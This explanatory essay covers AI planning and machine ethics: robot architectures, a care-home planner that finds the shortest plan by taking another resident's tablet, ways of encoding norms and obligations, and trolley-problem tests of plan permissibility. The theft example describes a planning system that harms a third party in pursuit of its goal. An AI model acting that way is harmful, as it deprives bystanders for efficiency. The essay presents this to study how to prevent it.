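# Can AI Planning Make Robots Behave Ethically, and Can It Amount to Practical Wisdom?

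## What does it mean for a robot to plan at the cognitive level?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with working out a course of action before carrying it out. A planning robot has a description of its surroundings, a list of the actions it can take, and a goal, which is a condition to bring about. A program called a planner then searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso write in *Automated Planning and Acting* that service robots, rescue robots, satellites and driverless cars need some deliberation of this kind because they face a wide variety of tasks and surroundings.

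A robot that chooses its own actions can succeed at its task and still do wrong. Machine ethics, a field that combines computer science and philosophy, studies how to prevent this. Planning raises two questions for the field. The first is whether a planner can keep a robot's behaviour within ethical limits. The second is whether what a planner does could ever amount to the kind of deliberation that virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle, requires of a good person.

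### Where deliberation sits in a robot

A robot spends most of its time on work that involves no planning. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) traces how roboticists came to separate this work from planning. Until about 1985, a robot usually built a model of the world from sensor data, made a plan from the model, and then executed the plan. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and if one step went wrong, the robot carried out the remaining steps in the wrong place. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to hit its emergency stop. Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture of 1986 led to robots that worked without plans. They moved fast and avoided collisions, but the most capable of them, Herbert, which fetched drink cans in an office, has no recorded run without a fault. At least three groups then arrived,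 more or less independently, at a design with three layers.

The bottom layer, the controller, connects sensors to motors through fast feedback loops. It handles motor control, such as holding a wheel at a set speed, and reactive behaviour, such as following a wall or stopping before an obstacle. Above it, the sequencer switches these behaviours on and off. The top layer, the deliberator, runs slow computations, mostly search. Gat assigns algorithms to layers by what they store. Those in the controller store almost nothing, those in the sequencer store memories of the past, and those in the deliberator store predictions about the future.

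The robot Alfred illustrates the division between controller, sequencer and deliberator. In a 1993 contest, it had to work out its position in a maze, search for a coffeepot and deliver it. The controller followed walls and slowed down near obstacles. When an obstacle lay dead ahead, the controller had no information for choosing left or right, so the sequencer chose. The sequencer also recorded the turns Alfred made along a wall. The deliberator compared this record with a map until only one position fitted, then searched for a path. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although Gat describes its deliberator as trivial by the standards of the field.

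A decision belongs to the deliberative layer when it needs prediction and there is time to compute an answer. In the lecture slides for *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Nau (2025) lists the questions facing a service robot that has to bring an object from one room to another, from the highest level to the lowest: which room the object is in, what route to take, what kind of door is in the way, and whether the gripper is close enough to the handle. Planning dominates near the top and moment-to-moment adjustment near the bottom. The survey *Deliberation for autonomous robots* also includes acting, monitoring, observing and learning under deliberation, so planning is only one part of it. The cognitive level of a robot is this upper region, where software represents the world, goals and actions explicitly and reasons ahead. Calling this level "cognitive" does not imply an inner life. Deliberation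 in Nau's sense needs a model, a search algorithm and a goal, but it "need not imply consciousness".

Many robots do not plan at the cognitive level. A robot vacuum cleaner copes with ordinary floors because its designer thought about them in advance. Other robots use a learned function that gives a movement for each situation. In *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) recommend such functions for skills like grasping, but warn that they are black boxes that are hard to explain or verify, which is a drawback when the robot works beside people. A person or another program can inspect an explicit plan before the robot moves.

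### A plan for fetching medicine

The simplest formal version of the task is classical planning. Ghallab and colleagues define a classical planning domain as Σ = (S, A, γ), where S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, and γ(s, a) is the state that results from performing a in s. A planning problem adds an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ solves the problem if performing its actions in order from s₀ leads to a goal state.

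Even small problems have too many states to list. Planners therefore describe a state through state variables, each with one value at a time. They describe an action through its preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and its effects, which are the changes it makes to the variables. All other variables keep their values.

Take a care home with three places in a row: Anna's room, the corridor and the dispensary. Anna is due a tablet, and hers, call it *a*, is in the dispensary. Ben lives across the corridor and takes the same drug. His tablet, *b*, is waiting on a tray in the corridor. The robot is in Anna's room with its gripper empty. The initial state is then:

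- robot = room
- gripper = empty
- pos(a) = dispensary
- pos(b) = corridor
- treated(Anna) = no

The goal is treated(Anna) = yes. Three kinds of action are available, with t standing for either tablet and x and y for places.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| move(x, y) | x adjoins y; robot = x | robot ← y |
| take(t, x) | robot = x; pos(t) = x; gripper = empty | gripper ← t; pos(t) ← robot |
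| give(t) | robot = room; gripper = t | gripper ← empty; pos(t) ← swallowed; treated(Anna) ← yes |

To solve this by hand, work forward from the initial state. Only move(room, corridor) is possible there. From the corridor the robot can go on to the dispensary or take *b* from the tray; going back leads nowhere new. A further step yields three new states: the robot in the dispensary holding *a*, in the dispensary holding *b*, or in Anna's room holding *b*. In Anna's room, with *b* in the gripper, give(b) reaches the goal. The search has looked at seven states, counting the initial one, and found this plan:

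move(room, corridor), take(b, corridor), move(corridor, room), give(b)

Fetching Anna's own tablet takes six actions, while stealing Ben's takes four. A decent carer would walk the extra stretch of corridor, but the planner returns the four-step plan. That plan is correct, and no shorter one exists. Ben's claim to his tablet appears nowhere in the variables, the preconditions or the goal, so a final state in which Ben goes without is as good as any other.

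One repair is to give the theft a high cost. In the textbook definition, each action can have a cost, and an optimal plan has the lowest total cost. If taking *b* costs 10 and every other action costs 1, the theft plan costs 13 and the honest trip costs 6. But this only sets how much extra work the robot will do to avoid stealing. With four more stretches of corridor before the dispensary, the honest trip costs 14, and the optimal plan is to rob Ben again. In the basic version of the formalism, the cost also depends only on the action, so taking *b* would still cost 10 if Ben had gone home and the tablet was spare.

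Another repair is to delete take(b, corridor) from the list of actions. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, presents removing the transitions that a rule forbids as the straightforward way to make an agent follow it. Within the model, the agent then cannot break the rule. Bench-Capon counts this as a defect, because unforeseen circumstances arise in which an agent ought to break a rule. Suppose the dispensary is locked, Anna's need is urgent and Ben is offering her his tablet. The robot has no action for accepting it. To do better, a planner needs a way to represent norms (statements of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden) and often conditions on the order of events.

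The example also makes the four assumptions of classical planning: the world is finite and changes only when the robot acts; every action has one predictable outcome; the robot always knows the current state; and there is no explicit time, only a sequence of steps. None of these assumptions holds in a care home. For example, Ben may pick up the tablet himself, or the gripper may drop it. Other formalisms, such as the Markov decision process, which gives each action several possible outcomes with known probabilities, relax the assumptions. Ghallab and colleagues still defend the classical model because it is simple to build and good enough where its errors are rare and have no severe consequences. That makes it reasonable for delivering parcels, but errors with medicines may have severe consequences.

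### Choosing among stored plans

An agent can also deliberate without generating plans. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a programmer writes the plans beforehand and the agent selects among them as it runs. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) defines beliefs as the information the agent holds, which may be incomplete or wrong, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is actively pursuing. Its example rule applies when the agent has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food. The agent adopts the goal of getting to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of getting home, eats, and records that it has eaten. It needs another stored plan to get to the shop, and it can switch goals or plans along the way.

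A BDI care robot might have a rule that when a resident needs a tablet and their own supply is in the dispensary, the robot goes there, takes a tablet and comes back. Nobody would write a rule for stealing from Ben, and anyone can read the rules to check. The planner, by contrast, produced the theft by combining three kinds of action that are each harmless on their own. But stored plans cover fewer situations. If staff move the tablets to a locked trolley and no rule mentions trolleys, the BDI robot is stuck, whereas a planner with an action for unlocking things could find a way to reach them. Stored plans can also be unsafe, since a carelessly written rule to fetch the nearest tablet would make the robot steal from Ben too.

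Fisher and colleagues use this readability to verify that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They run a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution of the agent's code. This is feasible because the deciding layer works with a small number of discrete facts, such as whether a reading has passed a threshold, and leaves the continuous sensor values to the layers below. The check guarantees the agent's choices but not their outcomes. If the robot mistook each tablet for the other, it could pass the check and still take Ben's.

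### Behaving ethically and deliberating well

Ethical theories fall into three broad families, which differ on why it is wrong to take Ben's tablet. According to consequentialist theories, whether an act is right depends on its results, so taking the tablet is wrong because Ben misses his dose. According to deontological theories, it depends on whether the act conforms to certain rules or duties, whatever the results, so taking the tablet is wrong because it belongs to Ben. Virtue ethics focuses on character. Good acts exemplify virtues such as honesty and kindness, and bad acts exemplify vices. To tell what a situation calls for, the agent needs practical wisdom, which is the excellence of deliberating well about how to act.

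A designer can build a robot on any of these theories without the robot itself holding one. Bench-Capon calls an agent weakly ethical if people would consider its behaviour ethical in a human being. A consequentialist designer supplies a function to maximise and a deontological designer supplies rules, but in both cases the designer does the ethical thinking. A strongly ethical agent would do that thinking for itself, and its motives would matter as well as its conduct. In 2019, Bench-Capon judged weakly ethical agents feasible but placed strongly ethical ones in the future, perhaps the distant future.

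Whether a robot can plan within ethical limits is a question only about weak ethics. Formal proofs and tests of behaviour can answer it, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside the robot. Whether planning can be good deliberation is a question about strong ethics, and well-behaved plans can't settle it, however many there are. Ghallab and colleagues are sceptical that it can. They argue that machines have no motivations, desires or feelings of their own that would make a moral choice meaningful, and that people remain responsible for what machines do. Good deliberation also doesn't guarantee staying within the limits, since an agent with practical wisdom would sometimes break a rule that a well-constrained planner can't break.

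The philosopher James Moor draws finer divisions in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical impact agents are those whose actions have ethical consequences of any sort, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. Alfred's collision stop and the care robot with the theft deleted from its actions are also implicit ethical agents. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and can resolve conflicts between principles. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

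Moor wants robot ethics to aim at explicit agents, which he describes as acting from ethics and not merely according to it. In his view, they no more need consciousness for this than for playing good chess. A planner that represented a rule about other people's medicine, and could weigh it against an emergency, could fairly be called explicit in Moor's sense. But it would still be only weakly ethical in Bench-Capon's sense, because a designer chose the rule and the weights.

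It is debatable how much a robot must do to count as an explicit ethical agent. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, claimed that a working robot already was one. The robot simulates the consequences of each of its possible next actions and chooses between them using rules for minimising harm. Winfield also calls it an "ethical zombie", because the rules compel it and it cannot justify its choices afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with Moor's account, on which the best evidence of a robot's ethical competence is the quality of the justifications it gives. But Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree, and a robot with a simulator and a few fixed rules is probably one of those cases. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright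 Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects the whole scale and argues that anything short of a full ethical agent is no agent at all. Even if that is right, a machine that is no agent can still take Ben's tablet, so the question about limits would remain. The question about deliberation would depend on whether a machine could ever be a full agent.

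## How can a planner represent an obligation?

The care robot took Ben's tablet because nothing in its planning problem counted against it. Suppose the home now adopts a norm that the robot must not take Ben's tablet, and that if it does, it must put a replacement on his tray. Anna's tablet in the dispensary would do as the replacement. The robot also gets a new action, put(t, x), which leaves the tablet it is holding at the robot's current place.

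A designer could write the first half of the norm in at least five ways.

| Encoding | Applied to Ben's tablet |
|---|---|
| Extra goal | Add pos(b) = corridor to the goal |
| Forbidden state | Discard every state in which gripper = b |
| Action cost | Charge 10 for take(b, corridor) |
| Temporal condition | Require G ¬(gripper = b), "never hold Ben's tablet" |
| Deontic operator | Assert O(¬take), "it is obligatory not to take Ben's tablet" |

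In the original problem, each of the first four representations leads the planner to the honest six-step plan. The deontic operator has no effect on the search until the designer connects the two.

### What each encoding loses

A goal constrains only the final state. With the extra goal, the robot could carry Ben's tablet around all afternoon, as long as it put the tablet back at the end. The goal would also become unreachable if Ben swallowed the tablet himself, which the norm is meant to let him do.

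Forbidding the state in which the robot holds Ben's tablet rules out every plan that leads to it, including plans the designer never thought of. But it treats a wrong act like an impossible one. If the robot mixes up the two tablets and picks up Ben's, it is already in a forbidden state. No plan from there satisfies the constraint, not even one that puts the tablet straight back.

An action cost lets the planner still choose such plans, but counts against them. In *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, Jones and Wray (2024) compared a ban with a cost for the same norm. Their simulated robot patrolled the edge of a warehouse and had to avoid grid cells with people in them. Its planner used A* search, which keeps extending whichever partial route has the lowest estimated total cost. One version of the search skipped occupied cells, and the other added an extra cost for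 entering them. In a simple layout, any cost above 4 kept the robot away from people. In a harder layout, the cost had to be above 8, just as a longer corridor required a higher cost in Ben's case.

Jones and Wray also ran the harder layout with too few moves allowed for a detour. The robot with the ban never set off. The robot with a cost of 9 completed its patrol by passing through an occupied cell, but it needed 14,654 decision cycles, compared with 1,448 for a cost of 5. They then let the robot with the ban relax it for one person at a time when no plan existed, and that robot finished in 3,913 cycles. They point out that a robot can measure how much a barrel in its path slows it down, but the cost of disturbing someone is hard to estimate. If both are numbers in the same sum, the planner cannot distinguish effort from wrongdoing.

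A temporal condition covers the whole course of events. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, write a robot's values in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). Carrying out a plan of k actions produces a history of k + 1 states, and each formula is true or false of that history. Formulas combine basic facts with "not", "and" and these operators:

- X p ("next"): there is a next state, and p holds in it.
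- p U q ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds until then.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later point in the plan.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later point.

In LTLf, ¬treated U checked means that Anna gets no tablet until the robot has checked the label. If h stands for "the robot is holding Ben's tablet", then G ¬h means that the robot never holds it. This formula is false in the four-step theft, because h is true after the second and third actions. But LTLf does not distinguish "will not" from "ought not", so G ¬h cannot express that the robot held the tablet and should not have.

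Deontic operators mark this difference. O p means that p is obligatory, P p that it is permitted, and O(¬p) that it is forbidden. O(¬take) and take can both be true, and together they describe a violation. With these operators, a rule can also grant permission. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes weak permission, where no rule forbids an act, from strong permission, where a rule explicitly allows it and can override a ban. The other four encodings have only weak permission. However, O(¬take) doesn't specify which plans the planner should prefer, so the designer has to add that.

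### A duty that arises from a wrong

The second half of Ben's norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only after the robot has broken another. The law contains real examples: *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies one in Article 20 of the EU's AI Act. For the care robot, three plans matter:

- **Honest:** fetch *a* from the dispensary and give it to Anna (six actions).
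- **Amends:** take *b*, give it to Anna, then fetch *a* and put it on Ben's tray (nine actions).
- **Theft:** take *b*, give it to Anna and stop (four actions).

The norm ranks honesty above amends and amends above theft. A hard constraint cannot reproduce this ranking, because it only sorts plans into accepted and rejected. The constraint G ¬h accepts the honest plan and rejects the other two, so it doesn't distinguish amends from theft. Let r mean that a replacement is on Ben's tray. The constraint G(h → F r), "whenever the robot holds Ben's tablet, a replacement follows", accepts both honesty and amends, so it permits taking the tablet if a replacement follows. A planner that minimizes the time to treat Anna would then choose amends, because Anna gets a tablet at the fourth step instead of the sixth. Imposing both constraints is equivalent to imposing G ¬h alone, because any plan that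 satisfies G ¬h also satisfies the other.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, uses a case of this kind to argue that temporal logic may be unsuitable for norms. Unlike other constraints, an obligation can be broken without making the description of the world inconsistent. But if G ¬h stands for the ban, then "the ban is in force and the robot is holding the tablet" becomes G ¬h ∧ h, which is a contradiction. A rule that requires amends under this condition can therefore never apply.

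Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. The paradox in Governatori's paper relies on reading "permitted" as "will eventually happen", which they reject. Without that reading, temporal logic can sort courses of events correctly. Fitted to Ben's tablet, their scheme is:

- Fully compliant: G ¬h
- Weakly compliant: F h ∧ G(h → F r)
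- Violating: F(h ∧ ¬F r)

Every plan satisfies exactly one of these formulas. A planner that preferred full compliance to weak compliance, and weak compliance to violation, would handle Ben's case correctly. Alechina and colleagues have the stronger argument, but the formulas only record conclusions that a person has already reached. If the home decides that the robot may take the tablet when Ben offers it, someone has to rewrite all three formulas.

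Not everyone accepts that norms differ from constraints. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) encodes norms as global constraints on which possible worlds are acceptable. This encoding allows for violations only if the actual world can be an unacceptable one, so a planner that discards unacceptable states cannot allow for violations.

Penalties can produce the right order if they attach to norms rather than actions. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives each norm a positive weight and chooses the decision that minimises the total weight of broken norms. Suppose the ban has weight w₁ and the duty to replace the tablet has weight w₂. The total is then 0 for honesty, w₁ for amends and w₁ + w₂ for theft, so the order is the same for any positive weights. When several norms interact, though, the designer has to choose the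 weights with care. In one of the paper's examples, a car should move right for an emergency vehicle (weight 1), but not if a cyclist is there (weight 2). A car that can't tell whether there is a cyclist assumes the worst and stays put, even if the space is clear. The method picks a single decision, so a planner would have to extend it to sequences of actions.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Logics of obligation have had their own trouble with broken duties. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) sets out the classic puzzle, about a thief who ought to be punished. For the care robot it runs:

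1. The robot ought not to take Ben's tablet: O(¬take).
2. It takes the tablet: take.
3. If it takes the tablet, it ought to replace it: take → O(replace).
4. It ought to be that if the robot doesn't take the tablet, it doesn't put another on the tray, since Ben might swallow both: O(¬take → ¬replace).

The four sentences are reasonable together. But in standard deontic logic, the first formal system of this kind, sentences 2 and 3 imply O(replace), while 1 and 4 imply O(¬replace). The system does not allow both, so the four sentences contradict one another.

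Defeasible deontic logic avoids the contradiction. Governatori and colleagues define a theory in this logic as a set of facts, a set of rules and a superiority relation, which settles which of two conflicting rules is stronger. A defeasible rule gives its conclusion unless another rule blocks it. The arrow ⇒O introduces an obligation and ⇒P introduces a permission. Ben's case needs three rules, with r₂ stronger than r₁:

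- r₁: bens_tablet ⇒O ¬take ⊗ replace
- r₂: offered ⇒P take
- r₃: ¬take ⇒O ¬replace

The sign ⊗ is the compensation operator. Under r₁, the robot must not take the tablet, and if it does, it must replace the tablet. An obligation can be derived only if at least one applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite is overridden by a stronger one.

| Facts | Conclusions |
|---|---|
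| The tablet is Ben's; the robot has not taken it | It must not take the tablet and must not leave an extra one |
| The tablet is Ben's; the robot has taken it | It has broken its duty and must replace the tablet |
| The tablet is Ben's; he offered it; the robot has taken it | It had permission and owes no replacement |

The contradiction disappears because r₃ applies only if the robot has not taken the tablet, and an obligation not to take it does not satisfy that condition.

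Ben's offer is an exception that cancels the duty, so the robot has done nothing wrong. Replacing what was taken only compensates for breaking the duty, which still applies. Systems in which the narrower rule always overrides the broader one can confuse the two, a difficulty that *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) raises for defeasible logics. Because "If you have taken it, replace it" is narrower than "do not take it", such a system could wrongly treat it as an exception.

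The compensation operator suits contracts particularly well. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. A customer who pays late with 10% interest has broken two rules if the contract is written as three separate rules, but has complied to a lower degree if it is written as a single chain. Ben may not feel that a replacement makes the theft even partly compliant. A planner that uses such chains therefore still has to prefer keeping the first obligation to compensating for breaking it.

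A robot can repeat this reasoning while it plans, because the time the reasoning takes grows in proportion to the size of the theory. A simulated robot arm does this in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026).

### Norms that change in conversation

In Ben's case, the designer ranks the rules in advance. But people usually state their wishes one at a time and revise them later. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a method for handling this. In its running example, Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she lets it tell her husband about her prescriptions. After she has children, she says it must tell them about her health conditions.

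The agent stores each statement as a norm frame, whose main parts are the context in which the norm is active, the behaviour it applies to, and an evaluation of that behaviour as obligatory, optional or impermissible. From these statements it infers what Karli currently believes to be permissible. It also needs a default for matters she has never mentioned. Olson and colleagues recommend prohibitive closure for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information, which means the agent treats an act as impermissible unless it can prove otherwise. For simple acts such as walking or sitting, they recommend permissive closure, which allows anything the agent cannot prove impermissible.

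Statements often conflict. Under prohibitive closure, a permission survives a conflict with a prohibition only if it came later and every case it covers is also covered by the prohibition. Otherwise, the prohibition defeats it. A prohibition that is narrower than the permission, or only partly overlaps with it, therefore wins regardless of which came first.

| Karli's statements | Result |
|---|---|
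| Do not share my records; *later*, you may tell my husband my prescriptions | Her husband may know her prescriptions; the rest stays private |
| You must tell my children my health conditions; *later*, do not share my records | Nobody may know, including the children |
| You may share my records; do not tell my husband my prescriptions (either order) | The agent may share everything except her prescriptions with him |
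| You may share my records; do not upset my husband (either order) | The agent may share them unless this would upset him |

Olson and colleagues prove that these rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible in the same context. They also built SocialBot, a dialogue agent that stores people's preferences about food, drink and academic topics and answers questions about them. It plans by breaking a task into smaller ones until it reaches actions it can perform. Before it reveals a preference, it must prove that the owner would permit this. If it can't prove this, it replies that it can't say.

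The researchers tested SocialBot on 1,536 generated dialogues, which covered all the combinations of conflicts, preferences, norms and questions in their design. In each dialogue, a user states two preferences and two norms, and SocialBot is then asked about the preferences. It answered correctly every time. In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, and then allows sharing his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the right answer is "I can't say".

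But Plato may well have meant to let Socrates know about the juice. The researchers supplied the right answers, so a perfect score shows that the program follows their rules, not that the rules match what people mean. The test also covers only one type of action, sharing preferences, in artificial dialogues. The method considers one person's norms at a time, so it couldn't weigh Karli's wishes against her husband's. It also needs background knowledge to work out which norms conflict, such as the fact that prescriptions are part of a medical record.

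### Guard rails and motives

Olson and colleagues treat norms as "guard rails, rather than motivators". Their system reduces "you must" to "you may", so an obligation never causes it to act. When Karli says that the system must share her records with her children, it gains permission to answer if a child asks, but it never tells them unasked. A care robot with this design would leave Ben's tablet alone, but if it took the tablet by mistake, it would not go to the dispensary to fulfill its duty to replace it.

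One clear advantage of this design is that nobody can make the agent act just by telling it that something is obligatory. That makes it a sensible choice for privacy, where the main danger is revealing too much, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that finds a resident who has fallen.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, explains why blocking bad actions cannot make up for this. Guard rails enforce safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, so any violation has occurred by some definite point. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, because the good thing could still happen later. In one version of Dargasz's example, an agent delivers packages across a bridge while people who have fallen into the river wait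 in the water, unable to climb out but in no danger of drowning. The agent could put off the rescue forever without any action breaking a constraint. It cannot do so in a finite plan that satisfies F rescued, because the rescue must happen by the last state. But a planner that searches for such plans is in effect treating the rescue as a goal.

Dargasz divides obligations into moral constraints and moral goals. For an agent making a delivery in a world with a bridge, not pushing people off the bridge is a moral constraint, and a filter blocks actions that would violate it. Rescuing them is a moral goal. When the agent infers that it must rescue someone, it suspends the delivery and hands control to a component trained for rescues. A prototype worked this way in simulation.

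The idea that obligations should produce goals or plans is not new. Jones and Wray expected to encode obligations as additional goals, although their warehouse experiment tested only a prohibition. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes an architecture called BOID, which adds obligations to the beliefs, desires and intentions of a BDI agent. A selfish BOID agent puts its desires first, and a socially responsible one puts its obligations first. The paper also describes an approach that adds new plans to the agent's library whenever the agent adopts an obligation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes EMIL-A, an architecture in which the agent recognises a norm, forms a belief and a goal from it, and then generates a plan.

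A planner can give weight to an obligation without being motivated by it. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) write in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* that the role of an obligation is "to motivate the agent". In their planner, each norm has an action that triggers it, an action it requires or forbids, a deadline and a penalty. In their earthquake example, an agent that detects poison in the water must stop its distribution within two time units or incur a penalty of 10. The planner maximises the value of the goals it achieves minus the penalties it incurs. Opening a field hospital is worth 25, so a plan that opened it and left the poisoned water running would still score 15.

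Their definition also requires a plan to achieve at least one of the agent's goals. An agent with no achievable goal therefore has no valid plan for stopping the water, however large the penalty. The duty also begins only when the plan includes detecting the poison, so a plan that leaves out detection avoids both the duty and the penalty.

To act because of an obligation, a planner needs a trigger that depends on the world and not on its own choices. Suppose a care robot must tell a nurse whenever a resident misses a dose. The robot must keep checking for missed doses even when nobody asks. A missed dose must then create a goal that is enough to justify a plan and can interrupt whatever the robot is doing. The goal's urgency compared with other duties depends on how values are ranked.

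The goal must also stay linked to the norm behind it. If the nurse already knows, the robot should drop the goal. If the robot fails to tell the nurse, the failure should count as a broken duty and trigger whatever compensation is due. An ordinary goal has no such link. A robot might pass the news on to the nurse only because its charger is in the nurse's office. One way to test whether it is acting because of the obligation is to delete the norm and see whether it still goes to the nurse. If it stops, it was acting because of the obligation in a limited but real sense, although a person chose the obligation for it.

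## How can a machine judge whether a whole plan is morally permissible?

The norms about Ben's tablet concern one kind of action, so a planner can apply them by checking each step as it adds it. Some moral judgements, however, depend on the whole plan. A bad step may be necessary for a good end. If Anna urgently needs a tablet at two in the morning, the robot has to wake her, and a robot that rejected every step that made things worse would never treat her. Steps that are harmless alone can also do harm together. If the robot parks a medicine trolley in the corridor and switches off the light, a resident may fall over the trolley in the dark.

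In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) judge a plan as a whole. They define six ethical principles as conditions on plans, try the definitions on two versions of the trolley problem, and work out how much computation each principle requires.

### Six principles for plans

Lindner and colleagues add two things to classical planning. The first is events that happen at set times whatever the robot does, such as a train passing. The second is a utility function u, which assigns a number to every action the robot can take and every fact that can hold. The number is negative for morally bad, zero for neutral and positive for good. The value of a state is the sum of the values of the facts that hold in it. An action can have a negative value even if all its effects are good.

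| Principle | A plan is permissible if |
|---|---|
| Deontological | No action in it has a negative value |
| Utilitarian | No reachable state has a higher value than its final state |
| Do-no-harm | Every bad fact in its final state would still hold there, whichever of its actions the robot skipped |
| Asimovian | No alternative plan avoids any bad fact in its final state |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | No bad fact in its final state is a means to the goal |
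| Double effect | No action is bad, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no bad fact is a means to the goal, and the final state has a positive value |

The Asimovian principle is named after Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Double effect is a much older doctrine, with roots in Catholic theology, for acts with both good and bad consequences. It requires the agent to intend something good and nothing bad. The definition treats the planner's goal as its intention, which is convenient because the goal is stated explicitly.

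### Deleting steps and rerunning the plan

Several of these principles depend on what would have happened otherwise. To find out, a program replaces some of the plan's actions with ones that do nothing and simulates the plan again from the start. If a later action's preconditions are no longer met, the simulation skips that action and continues.

Suppose a modeller adds a variable for Ben's tray and assigns a value of −1 to the tray being empty, 5 to Anna being treated, and 0 to everything else. The four-step theft leaves the tray empty. If the program deletes take(b, corridor), the robot has nothing to give, so the simulation skips give(b) and the tray stays full. The robot could therefore have avoided the harm, so the do-no-harm principle forbids the plan.

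The program has to try every combination of the plan's actions, not just the whole plan or single steps. For example, a robot might mop up a spill and later spill water in the same place. The floor ends up wet if the robot does both or neither. It ends up dry only if the robot mops and doesn't spill the water later, so the program has to check that combination to find that the wet floor was avoidable.

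To test whether a bad fact is a means to the goal, the program deletes effects instead of actions and checks whether the goal still comes about. It again has to try every combination of deletions. If a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see, the person can still see when the light from either one is deleted, and only deleting both shows that light was the means. Always deleting every occurrence would also be wrong, because if a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while deleting one changes it.

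Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) proposed an earlier, simpler test for means in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, which expresses the doctrine in a logic with operators for belief, intention and obligation, and sketches a version for planners. In that version, one effect is a means to another if some action in the plan requires the first and a later action produces the second. In a 2018 workshop version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, then serves Bob and then Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets hers later, so the test wrongly counts Bob's wish as a means to Alice's tea. Deleting Bob's wish and rerunning the plan correctly shows that it is not a means, because Alice still gets her tea.

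Benninger (2018) found a weakness in the deletion test while building a planner for the do-no-harm principle, described in *Moral Planning*. If each move names its starting square, deleting one move leaves the robot in the wrong place for all the later ones. The simulation then skips those too, instead of showing where they would have led, so the planner can miss a harm that the robot could have avoided. The care robot's move(x, y) has this defect. Benninger rewrote the moves in the form "go one square right", which fixed the problem but increased the time needed to prepare a small puzzle from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds.

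### The switch and the footbridge

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people think it permissible to pull the lever but not to push the man.

Lindner and colleagues assign a value of 5 to the five people's survival and −5 to their death, and a value of 1 to the one person's survival and −1 to his death. Pulling the lever has a value of 0, and pushing the man has a value of −1. In both cases, the goal is that the five survive, and the final value is 5 − 1 = 4 if the agent acts and −5 + 1 = −4 if it doesn't.

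| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing (either case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
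| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

The utilitarian principle can't distinguish the two cases, because the final values are the same. Do-no-harm can't either, because in both cases the one man would have lived if the bystander had not acted. Under the Asimovian principle, no option is permissible, because whatever the bystander does, somebody dies who would have lived under another choice.

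The means test does separate the two cases. If the program deletes the man's death on the side track, the trolley still leaves the main track and the five survive, so his death was only a side effect. If it deletes the effect of the push, the man stays on the bridge, the trolley runs on and the five die, so his death on the track was a means of saving them.

Doing nothing does not reach the goal, so strictly speaking it is not a plan for this problem. If one applies the definitions anyway, it fails double effect because its final value is −4. Double effect then forbids both options on the footbridge. This is odd, since forbidding the push usually means that one should refrain from it.

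### How much work the checks take

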